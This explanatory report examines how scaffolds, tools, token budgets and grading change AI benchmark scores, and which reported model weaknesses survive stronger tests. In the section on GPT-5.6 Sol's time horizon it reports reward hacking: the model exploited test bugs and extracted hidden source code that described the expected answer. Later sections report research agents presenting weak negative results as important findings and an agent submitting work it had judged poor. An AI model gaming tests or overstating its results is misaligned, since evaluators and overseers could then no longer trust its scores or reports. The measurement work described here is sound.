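Outside developers report nearly perfect scores from models older than Astra. Agno, which makes software for AI agents, reports in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* that GPT-5.6 scored 100% in its scaffold. That was a "warm" run, which apparently began with notes from earlier play. The model's best "cold" run on Agno's leaderboard scored 96.15%. Opus 5 scored 30.2% in the official test, but Strands Agents, another maker of agent software, reports 99.95% for the same model and says that it reached 100% in a scaffold by NVIDIA.

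Notes can contain a lot of knowledge about the benchmark. In Agno's scaffold, a small Gemini model scored 37.33% when it started without notes and 96.42% when it was given notes written by GPT-5.6. The higher score mostly shows that the small model could follow a good guide. ARC Prize made a similar point more crudely when it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves.

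The Strands result has a different explanation. Its scaffold saved each game's history in text files and let Opus 5 search them and write and run Python. As with the Tower of Hanoi, the program did work that the model would otherwise have done in its own text. Astra also wrote programs when ARC Prize tried it in a research scaffold with code execution. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols, and another to check its predictions against the screen. ARC Prize (2026) reports that the first interim prize in its 2026 competition went to a scaffold in which a small open model plays by writing Python.

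It is unclear how well these scores would carry over to unpublished games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier than the others, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private set. Either way, developers can study the public games and adjust a scaffold until it wins. Scaffold builders still rely on these 25 games, which *VISTA* (October 2026) also uses to evaluate its scaffold. Strands has released its code, so ARC Prize could run Opus 5 in that scaffold on the semi-private games, where the model scored 30.2% without it.

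## How far do scaffolds and budgets move scores on computer tasks?

The scaffolds that helped models play ARC-AGI-3's games work in much the same way as those that repair software or search programs for security flaws. They run a loop:

1. The scaffold sends the model the task and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model writes a command, often after a few lines of reasoning. On a software task, the command might list the files in a folder or run a test.
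3. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the record.
4. The loop starts again, until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit.

Whoever builds the scaffold has to make several choices, and each can change the score:

| Part of the scaffold | What the builder decides |
|---|---|
| Tools | Which programs the model can call, such as a file editor or a Python interpreter |
| Memory | How much of the record the model sees, and what to drop when it grows too long |
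| Retries | How many fresh attempts the model gets at each task |
| Selection | Which attempt counts, such as the first one that passes a check |
| Token budget | How much text the model may read and write before the run ends |

### Security exercises with and without a debugger

In April 2024, researchers at Meta published a set of security exercises that language models mostly failed. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could find an input that exploits a flaw in a small program. The researchers generated many of the programs at random so that models could not have memorised the solutions. A full solution earned 1 point, and some exercises gave partial credit. Most models scored 0 on the buffer overflow exercises, which involve a common type of memory error. The researchers concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt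 cyber attack or defence.

Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws in software, repeated two categories of the test with a scaffold called Naptime. They point out that in Meta's set-up, the model received a program's source code and had to reply with only the answer, so it could not write out any reasoning or try anything first.

Naptime let the model reason at length, look up parts of the code, run Python, and use a debugger, which shows what a program is doing while it runs. It also checked automatically whether an attempt had worked. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps. These are the scores for buffer overflows, counting the best attempt at each exercise:

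| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Google announced a twentyfold improvement over the 0.05 that Meta had reported for GPT-4 Turbo. This improvement combines the effects of the scaffold and the extra attempts. With a single attempt, the scaffold raised the score from 0.02 to 0.71. Twenty attempts with Meta's prompt reached only 0.20, and every success was partial, so Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at around 0.5 with more attempts.

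The same scaffold barely raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score. Glazunov and Brand suggest that smaller models struggle to carry out a long series of tool calls without a mistake. But the prompt was also part of the problem, because it didn't mention that the exercise involved a security flaw. When they added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 with 20 attempts. GPT-3.5 Turbo might have improved too, but they didn't report testing it.

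The second category, advanced memory corruption, had two faults of its own. Some crashes were hard to reproduce consistently, which Glazunov and Brand addressed by adding a standard error detector. Some programs also had an unintended and much easier solution, which they later removed. GPT-4 Turbo's scores show the effect of each change:

| Version of the test | Meta's set-up, 1 attempt | With error detector, 1 attempt | With error detector, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
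|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Easy solution removed | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

Google's announcement reported an improvement here from 0.24 to 0.76. On the corrected test, the error detector alone more than doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score for a single attempt, and Naptime then added only 6 points. With 20 attempts, Naptime added 23 points.

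The scores for repeated attempts also show that GPT-4 Turbo solved some exercises fairly reliably and others almost never, at least in runs of 16 steps. With a 32% chance on every exercise, it would have solved about 98% of them within ten attempts. It actually solved 51% within ten and 55% within twenty.

Glazunov and Brand did not claim that the models were ready for real work. Much of a security researcher's job is finding the right place to look in a large system, whereas every exercise was a short program that contained a flaw. In 2024, Google's researchers broadly agreed with Meta's about the models' practical value, but they showed that GPT-4 Turbo could do much better on the exercises than Meta's scores suggested.

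### A hacking contest for beginners

Naptime gave its models specialised tools, but much plainer scaffolds could also produce large gains. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, used InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 high-school-level security puzzles that each require finding a hidden piece of text. Earlier teams had reported 29%, 40% and 72%, and the Palisade team reached 95%.

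Those percentages come from different models and different sets of puzzles. Palisade left out 15 of the 100 puzzles, mostly because they needed web pages that were no longer available, while the 72% was scored on all 100. Even if all 72 solved puzzles were among Palisade's 85, that score would rise only to 85%, so Palisade's lead was at least ten points.

The results for GPT-4o, which Palisade tested in several set-ups, are a cleaner comparison:

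| Set-up | Puzzles solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|
| Original scaffold, 1 attempt | 26 |
| Original scaffold, 10 attempts | 43 |
| Palisade's scaffold, 5 attempts | 79 |
| The same, with OpenAI's o1-preview writing the plan | 81 |

The original scaffold allowed ten commands per attempt, showed the model only its last five, and cut each output to 500 characters. Agents often found the hidden text but ran out of turns before submitting it. Palisade's scaffold kept the whole record, allowed 30 commands, and asked the model to reason before each one and to write a plan along the way. It also had more security software installed.

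Turtayev and colleagues reversed the changes one at a time to see which mattered. The model solved four fewer puzzles after going back to ten commands, and three fewer without the additional software. The largest loss from a change to the set-up was eight puzzles, which occurred when the model no longer had to write its commands in a fixed format that the scaffold could always read. Each of these losses is much smaller than the difference between 43 and 79, so the gain must have come from several changes together.

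There are two reasons to discount the 95% somewhat. Palisade improved its scaffold over several weeks while testing it on the same puzzles, and had no separate puzzles to check it on. GPT models had also probably seen some of the puzzles in training. When the researchers told the agent to submit answers without solving anything, it got nine right, though seven of those puzzles may have been easy. But nine is small compared with the gain of 53, and memorised answers would also have helped GPT-4o in the original scaffold.

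### Repairing software

A similar gap appeared on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs in Python projects. To forecast how quickly agents would improve, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) needed a scaffold that treated all models alike. Theirs had a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, with a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens, and it deleted the oldest messages when the message history grew too long. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with this scaffold and 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use it.

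Pimpale and colleagues explain that top scaffolds usually spend more computation on each task and build in knowledge of the benchmark. A scaffold might, for instance, use one prompt to locate the fault and another to write tests, then try again if the repair fails. Some of the 29 points therefore came from people working out how to approach this kind of task. The researchers expected a much smaller gap on Cybench, a security benchmark. For January 2026 they forecast 55% with a simple scaffold and 66% with the best ones, compared with 54% and 87% on SWE-bench Verified. They attributed the smaller gap to how little effort developers had so far put into raising Cybench scores.

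OpenAI has since withdrawn SWE-bench Verified as a measure of coding ability. Its audit in February 2026 found that many of the tests it examined rejected correct repairs and that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. These faults cast doubt on both scores as measures of skill, but they are unlikely to explain the gap between the scores, since both came from the same model.

### Converting a scaffold into training compute

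A 29-point gain on one benchmark may be a larger improvement than a 29-point gain on another. Davidson and colleagues tried to make such gains comparable with the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would be needed to produce the same improvement.

One example is LATS, a scaffold that explores many possible solutions as a branching tree and tests them. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS did better than GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt. Outside estimates put training compute at about 2 × 10²⁴ operations for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. LATS therefore helped GPT-3.5 more than a tenfold increase in training compute would have, so its compute-equivalent gain is above 10. However, LATS tries five options at each of up to eight levels and calls the model twice for each option, so it can make up to 80 calls where an ordinary prompt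 needs one.

This example is weaker because OpenAI has not published either training figure, and GPT-4 probably differed from GPT-3.5 in more than the amount of training. Even with good figures, a large gain can simply mean that additional training does little for the benchmark. Davidson and colleagues extrapolated from results on competition mathematics and estimated a gain of 1,200,000 for one combination of fine-tuning and voting, but they called some of these estimates implausibly high. The gain of about 9 for chain of thought is probably too high as well. It comes from a comparison with a larger model that had received too little training for its size, which made extra computation look less useful than it is.

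The measure often cannot be calculated for agents, because a model without a scaffold cannot install a program or read an error message, no matter how long it is trained. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing agents in two different scaffolds instead, but there was little data for this in 2023.

### When a better scaffold adds little

Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard has since provided such data by running many models in both a general scaffold and one made for the benchmark. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed its results for 18 models and found that, in the most extreme cases, one scaffold reached the same accuracy as another at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance typically falls tenfold each year, so in those cases the right scaffold could cut costs as much as two years of progress would.

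Most specialised scaffolds improved accuracy on average, but some did so by using far more tokens. On ScienceAgentBench, which consists of data analysis tasks from scientific papers, the specialised scaffold consistently cut costs and improved accuracy. On GAIA, which asks questions that require web searches and other tools, the specialised scaffold helped some models and harmed others. The ranking of models changed substantially between scaffolds on most of the benchmarks, though not on SciCode, a test of scientific programming.

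Gundlach and colleagues also report that scaffolds explain more of the variation in scores than models do, but their calculation first adjusts for cost. Strong models tend to cost more, so the adjustment may remove part of the difference between strong and weak models. All their results also depend on using one general scaffold as the baseline, and a worse baseline would have made every alternative look better.

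A good simple scaffold leaves less room for improvement. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR mostly uses two general scaffolds. ReAct is a plain loop like the one described above. Triframe gets advice before each step, generates several possible actions and runs the one that other copies of the model rate highest. Companies had put great effort into their own programming scaffolds, so critics suspected that METR's results were too low.

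METR (2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Code with the ReAct scaffold, using Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex with the Triframe scaffold, using GPT-5. To judge whether any difference was more than chance, it recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

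This looks very different from CORE-Bench, where Claude Code greatly improved the same model's score. But CORE-Agent, the scaffold it replaced, may have limited the model, while ReAct gives few instructions that could interfere. It seems that a badly matched scaffold can lower a model's score a lot, and that elaborate features may add little to a plain loop that already works.

The company scaffolds may also have been poorly suited to the tasks. Developers mostly use Claude Code and Codex with a person checking in, but METR's agents work alone. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered further help, though there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR also used the standard GPT-5 rather than the version OpenAI had trained for Codex, though it doubted that the Codex version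 would have doubled the time horizon.

### When more tokens help

METR first gave Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens in both scaffolds, which could have been unfair if Claude Code used them up faster. To check, METR recalculated the score at each level of token use, counting runs still unfinished at that point as failures. If the curve of these scores flattens well before the limit, extra tokens are unlikely to matter. Claude Code's curve was still rising at the limit, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens and found that the time horizon barely changed.

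Tighter limits mattered more in the security exercises. When Glazunov and Brand raised the step limit from 16 to 32, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on advanced memory corruption rose from about 0.6 to 0.76 with 20 attempts. A larger budget helps runs that the limit cuts short, but not those in which the agent has already submitted a wrong answer. METR suspected that a prompt urging agents not to give up early might moderately improve Claude Code's results.

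### Cheating and the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

A set-up can also make a model look more capable than it is, as the unintended easy solutions did in Meta's exercises. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had run in ReAct. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts:

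| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not regard any of these three measurements as robust. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Counting it as failure may be too harsh, because the model might also have been able to solve the task properly. Excluding the attempts avoids both problems, but it removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative for a model this strong.

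Closing the loopholes and running the tasks again would give a better answer. Changing the prompt might also help, since METR believes the wording of the scaffold's prompts and of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. METR judged from the long-term trend, and from scores OpenAI supplied on other benchmarks, that Sol was not far beyond other leading models in software and research tasks. This makes 270 hours hard to believe, but it is too rough to decide between 11 hours and 71.

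## Which claimed weaknesses survived stronger tests?

Better tests, prompts, tools and models removed most of the failures described so far. A failure that remains counts as a persisting weakness only if it meets four conditions:

1. The test is valid. Every task has a solution, and the grading accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones.
2. People can do the task under similar conditions.
3. Current models fail at it, as the models in the first report did.
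4. They still fail in several serious set-ups, including some with tools.

These conditions rule out some well-known claims of weakness. The scores of zero on Checker Jumping may come from a faulty prompt or grader. People also find it hard to work out the shortest plan for a large task. Models without tools break down in calculations with thousands of steps, but leading models that can run code mostly do not.

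Six other claims stand as follows:

| Claim | Main gap in the evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Models can't recall a fact in reverse | A search tool gets round the problem | Fallen for models with search, open for bare models |
| Models can't correct their own errors | Most of the evidence predates reasoning models | Probably fallen for short problems, not for long tasks |
| Models lose the thread when instructions arrive in pieces | The tests cover neither current models nor people | Open |
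| Models invent facts even with search | Scores mix invention with other errors | Open |
| Models can't finish long computer tasks | Scores come from different versions of the test | Persists, but shrinking fast |
| Models can't do open-ended research | Only two papers | Persists, on thin evidence |

### Facts learned in one direction

Suppose a model's training data includes the made-up sentence "Elena Brandt is the mayor of Oldport" and nothing else about her. The model may learn to say who Elena Brandt is, yet fail to say who the mayor of Oldport is. Berglund and colleagues described this failure, known as the reversal curse, in 2023.

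Song, Han and Goodman's survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) traces the failure to recall facts in reverse order to the way language models learn. Training on "Elena Brandt is the mayor of Oldport" makes "the mayor of Oldport" more likely after "Elena Brandt is", but it doesn't train the model to produce her name after her office. BERT, an older model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, does not have the problem. More training data may not be enough to remove it, because most facts are rare and many will appear in only one order.

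All the remedies in the survey change the training data. Some researchers added reversed copies of sentences, and others shuffled the parts of a sentence while keeping each part intact. Training on the changed data produces new models, so the remedies' success is weak evidence about the original models.

The model doesn't need retraining if the sentence is in the prompt, because it can then read both halves, whichever one the question is about. A search tool therefore gets round the reversal curse whenever the fact is written somewhere the tool can find. A reasoning model might manage without a search tool, by listing people connected with Oldport and recalling what each one does. It is unclear whether current models still have the weakness without these aids, because most of the evidence comes from older models. Human memory is also partly one-way. For example, most people find the alphabet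 harder to recite backwards.

### Reviewing a finished answer

Jie Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models could not yet correct their own reasoning. When a model looked for mistakes in its answer and answered again without outside help, its scores tended to fall. Some earlier studies had found improvements, but they had used the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising.

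A lower score doesn't mean that the model found none of its mistakes. Suppose it answers a share a of the problems correctly, and that a review repairs a share f of the wrong answers and spoils a share b of the right ones. The new score is

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

A review raises a model's score only if it repairs more answers than it spoils. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the share of wrong answers repaired must be more than nine times the share of right answers spoiled. A review that repaired 20% of wrong answers and spoiled only 3% of right ones would lower the score from 90% to 89.3%. Asking the model to look for mistakes may add to the damage by implying that there are some.

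Reasoning models do much of this work before they answer. Reinforcement learning rewards correct results, so it also rewards a chain of thought in which the model notices a mistake and goes back to fix it. GPT-4 had made correct colourings of a network wrong when it checked them, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of its planning tasks without a validator. It probably caught some mistakes along the way, though the score doesn't show how many. Measuring f and b separately for a current model would be a better test of the 2023 claim.

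Results on long tasks are less encouraging. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes a benchmark of long desktop computer tasks and breaks down how agents spent their effort. Every model spent less than 7% of its effort recovering from or repairing its own mistakes. Even the best agent left four out of five tasks incomplete, so a lack of mistakes doesn't explain the low share.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

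Chat users often explain what they want bit by bit. To imitate this, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) cut complete instructions into pieces in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. One instruction was a word problem about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes, and wants 60. In the cut-up version, the first message asks only how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and each later message adds one fact.

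GPT-4o-mini played the user, choosing which piece of the instruction to reveal next and wording it to fit the conversation. The model under test was not told that more information was coming. The software graded each answer the model proposed and ended the conversation when one was correct, so the model could fail several times and still succeed. The study covered 15 models and 600 instructions for tasks including programming, database queries and elementary mathematics, with ten runs of each.

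Every model did worse on every kind of task when the instruction came in pieces. On average, scores were 39% lower than when the model received everything at once. Models kept 95% of their original score when they received all the pieces as a list in a single message, so rewording was not the main cause. Most of the loss came from inconsistency. A model's scores in its best runs fell by 16%, while the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled.

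The researchers then tried two ways of reminding the model, using the four tasks in which an answer is simply right or wrong:

| Set-up | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction at once | 93.0% | 86.8% |
| All pieces listed in one message | 90.9% | 84.4% |
| One piece per message | 59.1% | 50.4% |
| One new piece per message, with all earlier ones repeated | 65.3% | 61.8% |
| One piece per message, then a final message with all of them | 76.6% | 66.5% |

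Repeating the earlier pieces in every message recovered 18% of GPT-4o's loss and 31% of the smaller model's. The final reminder recovered about half of each model's loss, but it is less practical because a developer can't know which message will be a user's last.

Comparing the second and last rows of the table helps identify the cause. In both, the latest message contains every piece. In the last row, the model also receives the conversation so far, including its own wrong answers, and this history lowers GPT-4o's score by about 14 points. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with guesses, and then rely on those answers after the facts had changed.

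A scaffold could avoid this by sending the model all the user's messages so far as one new prompt each time, without the model's earlier answers. By the end of the conversation, the model would have much the same text as in the second row, so most of the loss should disappear. The method would fail if the user referred to an earlier answer, for instance by asking for a change to its third line.

Other remedies did little. Lowering GPT-4o's temperature from 1 to 0, the least random setting, shrank the gap between its good and bad runs from 17.8 points to 2.8 when the instruction was complete, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 when it came in pieces. Reasoning models didn't do better either. When the instruction came in pieces, OpenAI's o3 lost 36% of its score and DeepSeek-R1 lost 39%.

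These models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the results don't establish a weakness in current ones. No people took the test either, although a tutor probably wouldn't get the snowball problem wrong just because the facts came in five messages. The researchers also didn't tell the models how to handle such conversations, because they thought a developer can't foresee what kind of conversation will follow. But developers do know that users leave things out, so a standing instruction to ask for missing details before answering would be a fair remedy to test.

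### Invented facts with the sources at hand

A model with a search tool can open a page that contains the answer and still write something the page doesn't support. Having the page in the prompt makes a supported answer more likely but doesn't guarantee one. The model may also answer without searching, or misread what it finds.

It is hard to say how often this happens, because most scores combine invention with other errors. In one of the tasks used by Laban and colleagues, models received about twenty documents and had to write a summary with citations. Even with the complete instruction, the best model scored only 31 out of 100. The score measures both how much of the relevant information the summary covers and whether the citations are accurate, so a model that left things out and one that made things up could get the same result. The task also did not require models to search for documents.

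IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which models carry out legal assignments. A material factual error, such as an invented citation, reduces the whole assignment's score to zero. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra, which it launched in November 2026, passed more than twice as often as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. That puts Fable's pass rate below 50%, but an assignment can also fail for omitting something the brief requires.

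A direct test would split each answer into individual claims and compare each claim with the pages the model had opened. People should take the same test with the same search engine and the same amount of time. The model should also get a second pass to compare its draft with its sources, since this is an easy and obvious remedy.

### Long jobs on a desktop computer

The evidence that a weakness persists is strongest for long computer tasks. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent has to file an expense claim. It reads the rules in a guide, collects receipts from an email account, looks up charges on a bank's website, and finds an employee's details in an old report. While it is working, a new email changes what it has to do. The records also contain an inconsistency that the agent has to ask the user about before submitting the claim.

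The benchmark has 108 such tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. Tasks in the original OSWorld took about two minutes. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on a revised version of that older test, so short desktop tasks are no longer a good example of a weakness.

Each task in the new test has about 27 checkpoints. Testers report two scores, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Full completion is the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and the partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed. Opus 4.8 had the best result in June 2026, with 20.6% full completion and a partial score of 54.8%, and cost about $72 per task.

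Two people completed each task from start to finish to confirm that it was possible. The researchers also looked for loopholes and for correct solutions that the grader would reject. These checks are better evidence of a valid test than most benchmarks in earlier sections had. The completions don't quite give a human pass rate, because the people were also there to find faults in the tasks.

Changes to the set-up produced only small gains. When Opus 4.8 could send several actions at once, its full-completion rate rose from 18.5% to 20.6%, and Opus 4.7 gained about four points. GPT-5.5 stayed at 13% to 14% whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps. Too little use of code can't explain the failures either, since GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and other programmatic work. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a scaffold that adds a separate role for running shell commands. Its scores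 would not isolate the effect of the scaffold, because it also uses a Qwen model to play the user and help with grading, while the official runs used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Longer tasks were harder. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in that comparison completed a task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

Newer models have since overtaken the 20.6%. These figures for full completion come from Steel.dev, which tracks results on agent benchmarks, and from the software company Vellum:

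| Model or agent | Full completion | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | The benchmark's creators |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Sai | 28.3% | Simular AI, its developer |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | Meta, its developer |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.6% | Anthropic, its developer |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | Anthropic, its developer |

Claude Opus 5 has two scores, eight points apart. Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for its own run, so comparing Fable 5.1's 41.7% with the original 20.6% probably overstates the progress. Snorkel AI helped create the benchmark but did not develop either of the models it tested. Its figure for Opus 5 is a safer comparison, though the benchmark has changed since June.

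Even on that figure, the failures are becoming less severe. In Snorkel AI's run, the partial score on uncompleted tasks was 43% for Opus 4.8 and 54% for Opus 5, calculated by excluding completed tasks, which score 100%. An agent that gets halfway through an expense claim still hasn't filed it, but there is less left to fix.

Partial scores can also hide the weakness. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which Steel.dev identifies as a partial score on a subset of the tasks. A reader who compared it with 20.6% would conclude that the problem was nearly solved. When only fully completed tasks count, the best published result is still below 50%.

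### Research without a fixed target

AI systems are hard to test on much research because part of the work is deciding what would count as an answer. Filing an expense claim, by contrast, has a correct result, even if it takes a long time to reach. Scientific conferences could review papers written by AI systems, but a developer can submit many papers and report only the ones that are accepted.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) introduced another method, shadow evaluation, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent the main question of a research paper that was not yet public, so the agent could not look up the findings. The researchers who wrote that paper had spent months on the question, and they graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

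They did this with two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. For each one, Claude Opus 4.8, running in a scaffold called OpenClaw, had six days, $3,000 for model use, computing power for experiments, and full access to the web. It did all the engineering without human help. The authors gave the two papers Claude produced overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents proposed ideas close to the original authors' ideas, but tested them on small datasets they put together by hand or generated. They then presented weak negative results as important findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. They finished with hours left and more than half of the money unspent.

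The agents had instructions to get AI reviews as they worked, both from another copy of the model and from outside services. In dozens of rounds, the agent's self-review never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviews raised many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats. They therefore had less trouble finding errors than acting on them, and a single score for self-correction would not separate the two.

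Bad luck probably doesn't explain the rejections, because confident experts gave scores of 1 and 2, which are not borderline. Luck can affect closer decisions, and when NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them. Bias is a more serious concern, because the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers and already had their own answers to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues could measure this bias by giving the same graders a paper by another human team without telling them who wrote it.

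The original researchers also had months, while the agents had six days. But the agents left much of their time and money unused, so a shortage of either can't explain their failure. The scaffold doesn't seem to explain it either, because GPT-5.6 Sol showed nearly all the same faults when it repeated one of the two projects in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold.

Evidence on newer models is mixed. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes an exercise in which teams of biologists worked with the model. Most participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without it, but Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as treating small variations on existing work as new. The exercise doesn't repeat the test by Kirgis and colleagues, because it was in biology and people were in charge, but it suggests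 that one of the faults they found was still present in November 2026.

The same post cites METR's estimate that AI speeds up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. This is compatible with the rejections, since a model can save researchers a lot of time by doing the engineering while they choose the questions. However, according to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, had the closely related Fable 5.2 produce original academic research that was interesting and useful. This is one person's impression, without a comparison or a grader. Shadow evaluations with these newer models would be more informative.

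### Other candidates

In their survey, Song, Han and Goodman list many more failures and call some of them "fundamental", meaning that they come from the design of the models and affect many tasks. That label is a poor guide to which failures last. They apply it to arithmetic with long numbers, where reasoning and code have each brought large improvements. They also apply it to counting, which they say remains unreliable even in reasoning models, but a line of Python can do it.

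Theory of mind is a mixed case, since reasoning models now handle most of the altered stories but not all of them.

A better candidate is interference, in which old information gets in the way of new. If a long text changes the same value several times, a model may report an earlier value instead of the latest one. The survey cites evidence that this affects models much more than people, a comparison that the work on piecemeal instructions lacks. Again, though, the experiments used older models, and a scaffold could keep the current values in a separate file.

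### Is a missing check to blame?

Many of the reversals in earlier sections depended on an easy way to check an answer. A validator found the faults in GPT-4's plans, a debugger showed whether an attack had worked, and ARC's example grids ruled out most of the wrong programs. Open-ended research has no such check, and agents do much better on AI research that has one. Kirgis and colleagues cite projects in which agents beat human experts at two tasks where a program could score every attempt: speeding up the training of a small model and using weaker models to train stronger ones.

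The piecemeal instructions are a counterexample to at least the simplest version of this idea. Software can instantly check a database query or the answer to a word problem, yet GPT-4.1's score on database queries fell from 93% to 46% when the instruction came in pieces. OSWorld 2.0 is similar, since programs do nearly 90% of the scoring.

In both cases, however, only the tester can check the result. The model can run its query to confirm that it works, but this won't reveal a condition the user hasn't mentioned yet. An expense system will accept the wrong amount without an error message. These cases therefore better fit a narrower version of the idea, that failures last longest where the model gets no sign, while it is working, that something is wrong.

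Even this version has exceptions. The final reminder repeated every piece of the instruction, so GPT-4o had all it needed to check its answer against the requirements, but it still did worse than with a fresh prompt. The research agents had received dozens of critical reviews. Both GPT-4o and the agents had signs that something was wrong but kept to their early decisions. The reversal curse is a different kind of exception, because a model that remembers the fact in the forward direction can easily check a candidate name but has trouble coming up with one.

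GPT-6 Astra's best scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that models can give up a wrong idea when they get frequent feedback. Early guesses about a game's rules are often wrong, but every move changes the screen, which gives the model feedback.

An experiment on OSWorld 2.0 could distinguish between the two explanations. After each submission, the scaffold would list the checkpoints that had failed and let the agent continue. If the missing check is the main obstacle, the share of tasks fully completed should rise sharply. If the agents mostly stick to early decisions, they should keep patching the same faulty work, and a fresh copy of the model given the same list of failed checkpoints should do better.

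## Do prompts and tools reveal an ability or supply it?

Suppose a desktop agent files an expense claim correctly only after a scaffold lists the checkpoints it failed. The agent may have been able to do the job all along and only needed to be told where to look, or the list may have supplied the hardest part of the solution. The same disagreement arises over most of the earlier cases in which a failure disappeared without any change to the model's weights.

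Song and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 to solve the Tower of Hanoi with nine discs, which takes at least 511 moves. It failed in all five attempts when it had to write out the solution, but succeeded in all five when it could write a Python program and have an interpreter run it.

In *On Illusion of Thinking*, the newsletter writer msukhareva rejects successes in which a model writes a program that prints the moves. Apple's researchers wanted to know whether a model could reason its way through the moves, and msukhareva argues that such a program doesn't show this, especially if the model has memorized the program.

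The usual reply is that people rely on tools too, and an accountant who uses a spreadsheet can still do accounts. A model also has to understand a problem, at least in some practical sense, to write a program that solves it. This second point is weak for the Tower of Hanoi, because it is a textbook exercise, but stronger for less familiar problems.

### The horse that read its questioner

In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or stood out of sight. Questioners tensed and relaxed slightly as the taps reached the right number, and Hans reacted to these movements.

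Subbarao Kambhampati, the critic of planning claims, has made a similar charge against people who coax correct answers out of language models. A user who knows the answer can reject wrong replies, hint at the mistake and stop once the right reply appears. A model that answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin will end on the right answer 87.5% of the time if the user makes it toss again, up to twice, whenever it is wrong. Some early studies of self-correction had the same flaw.

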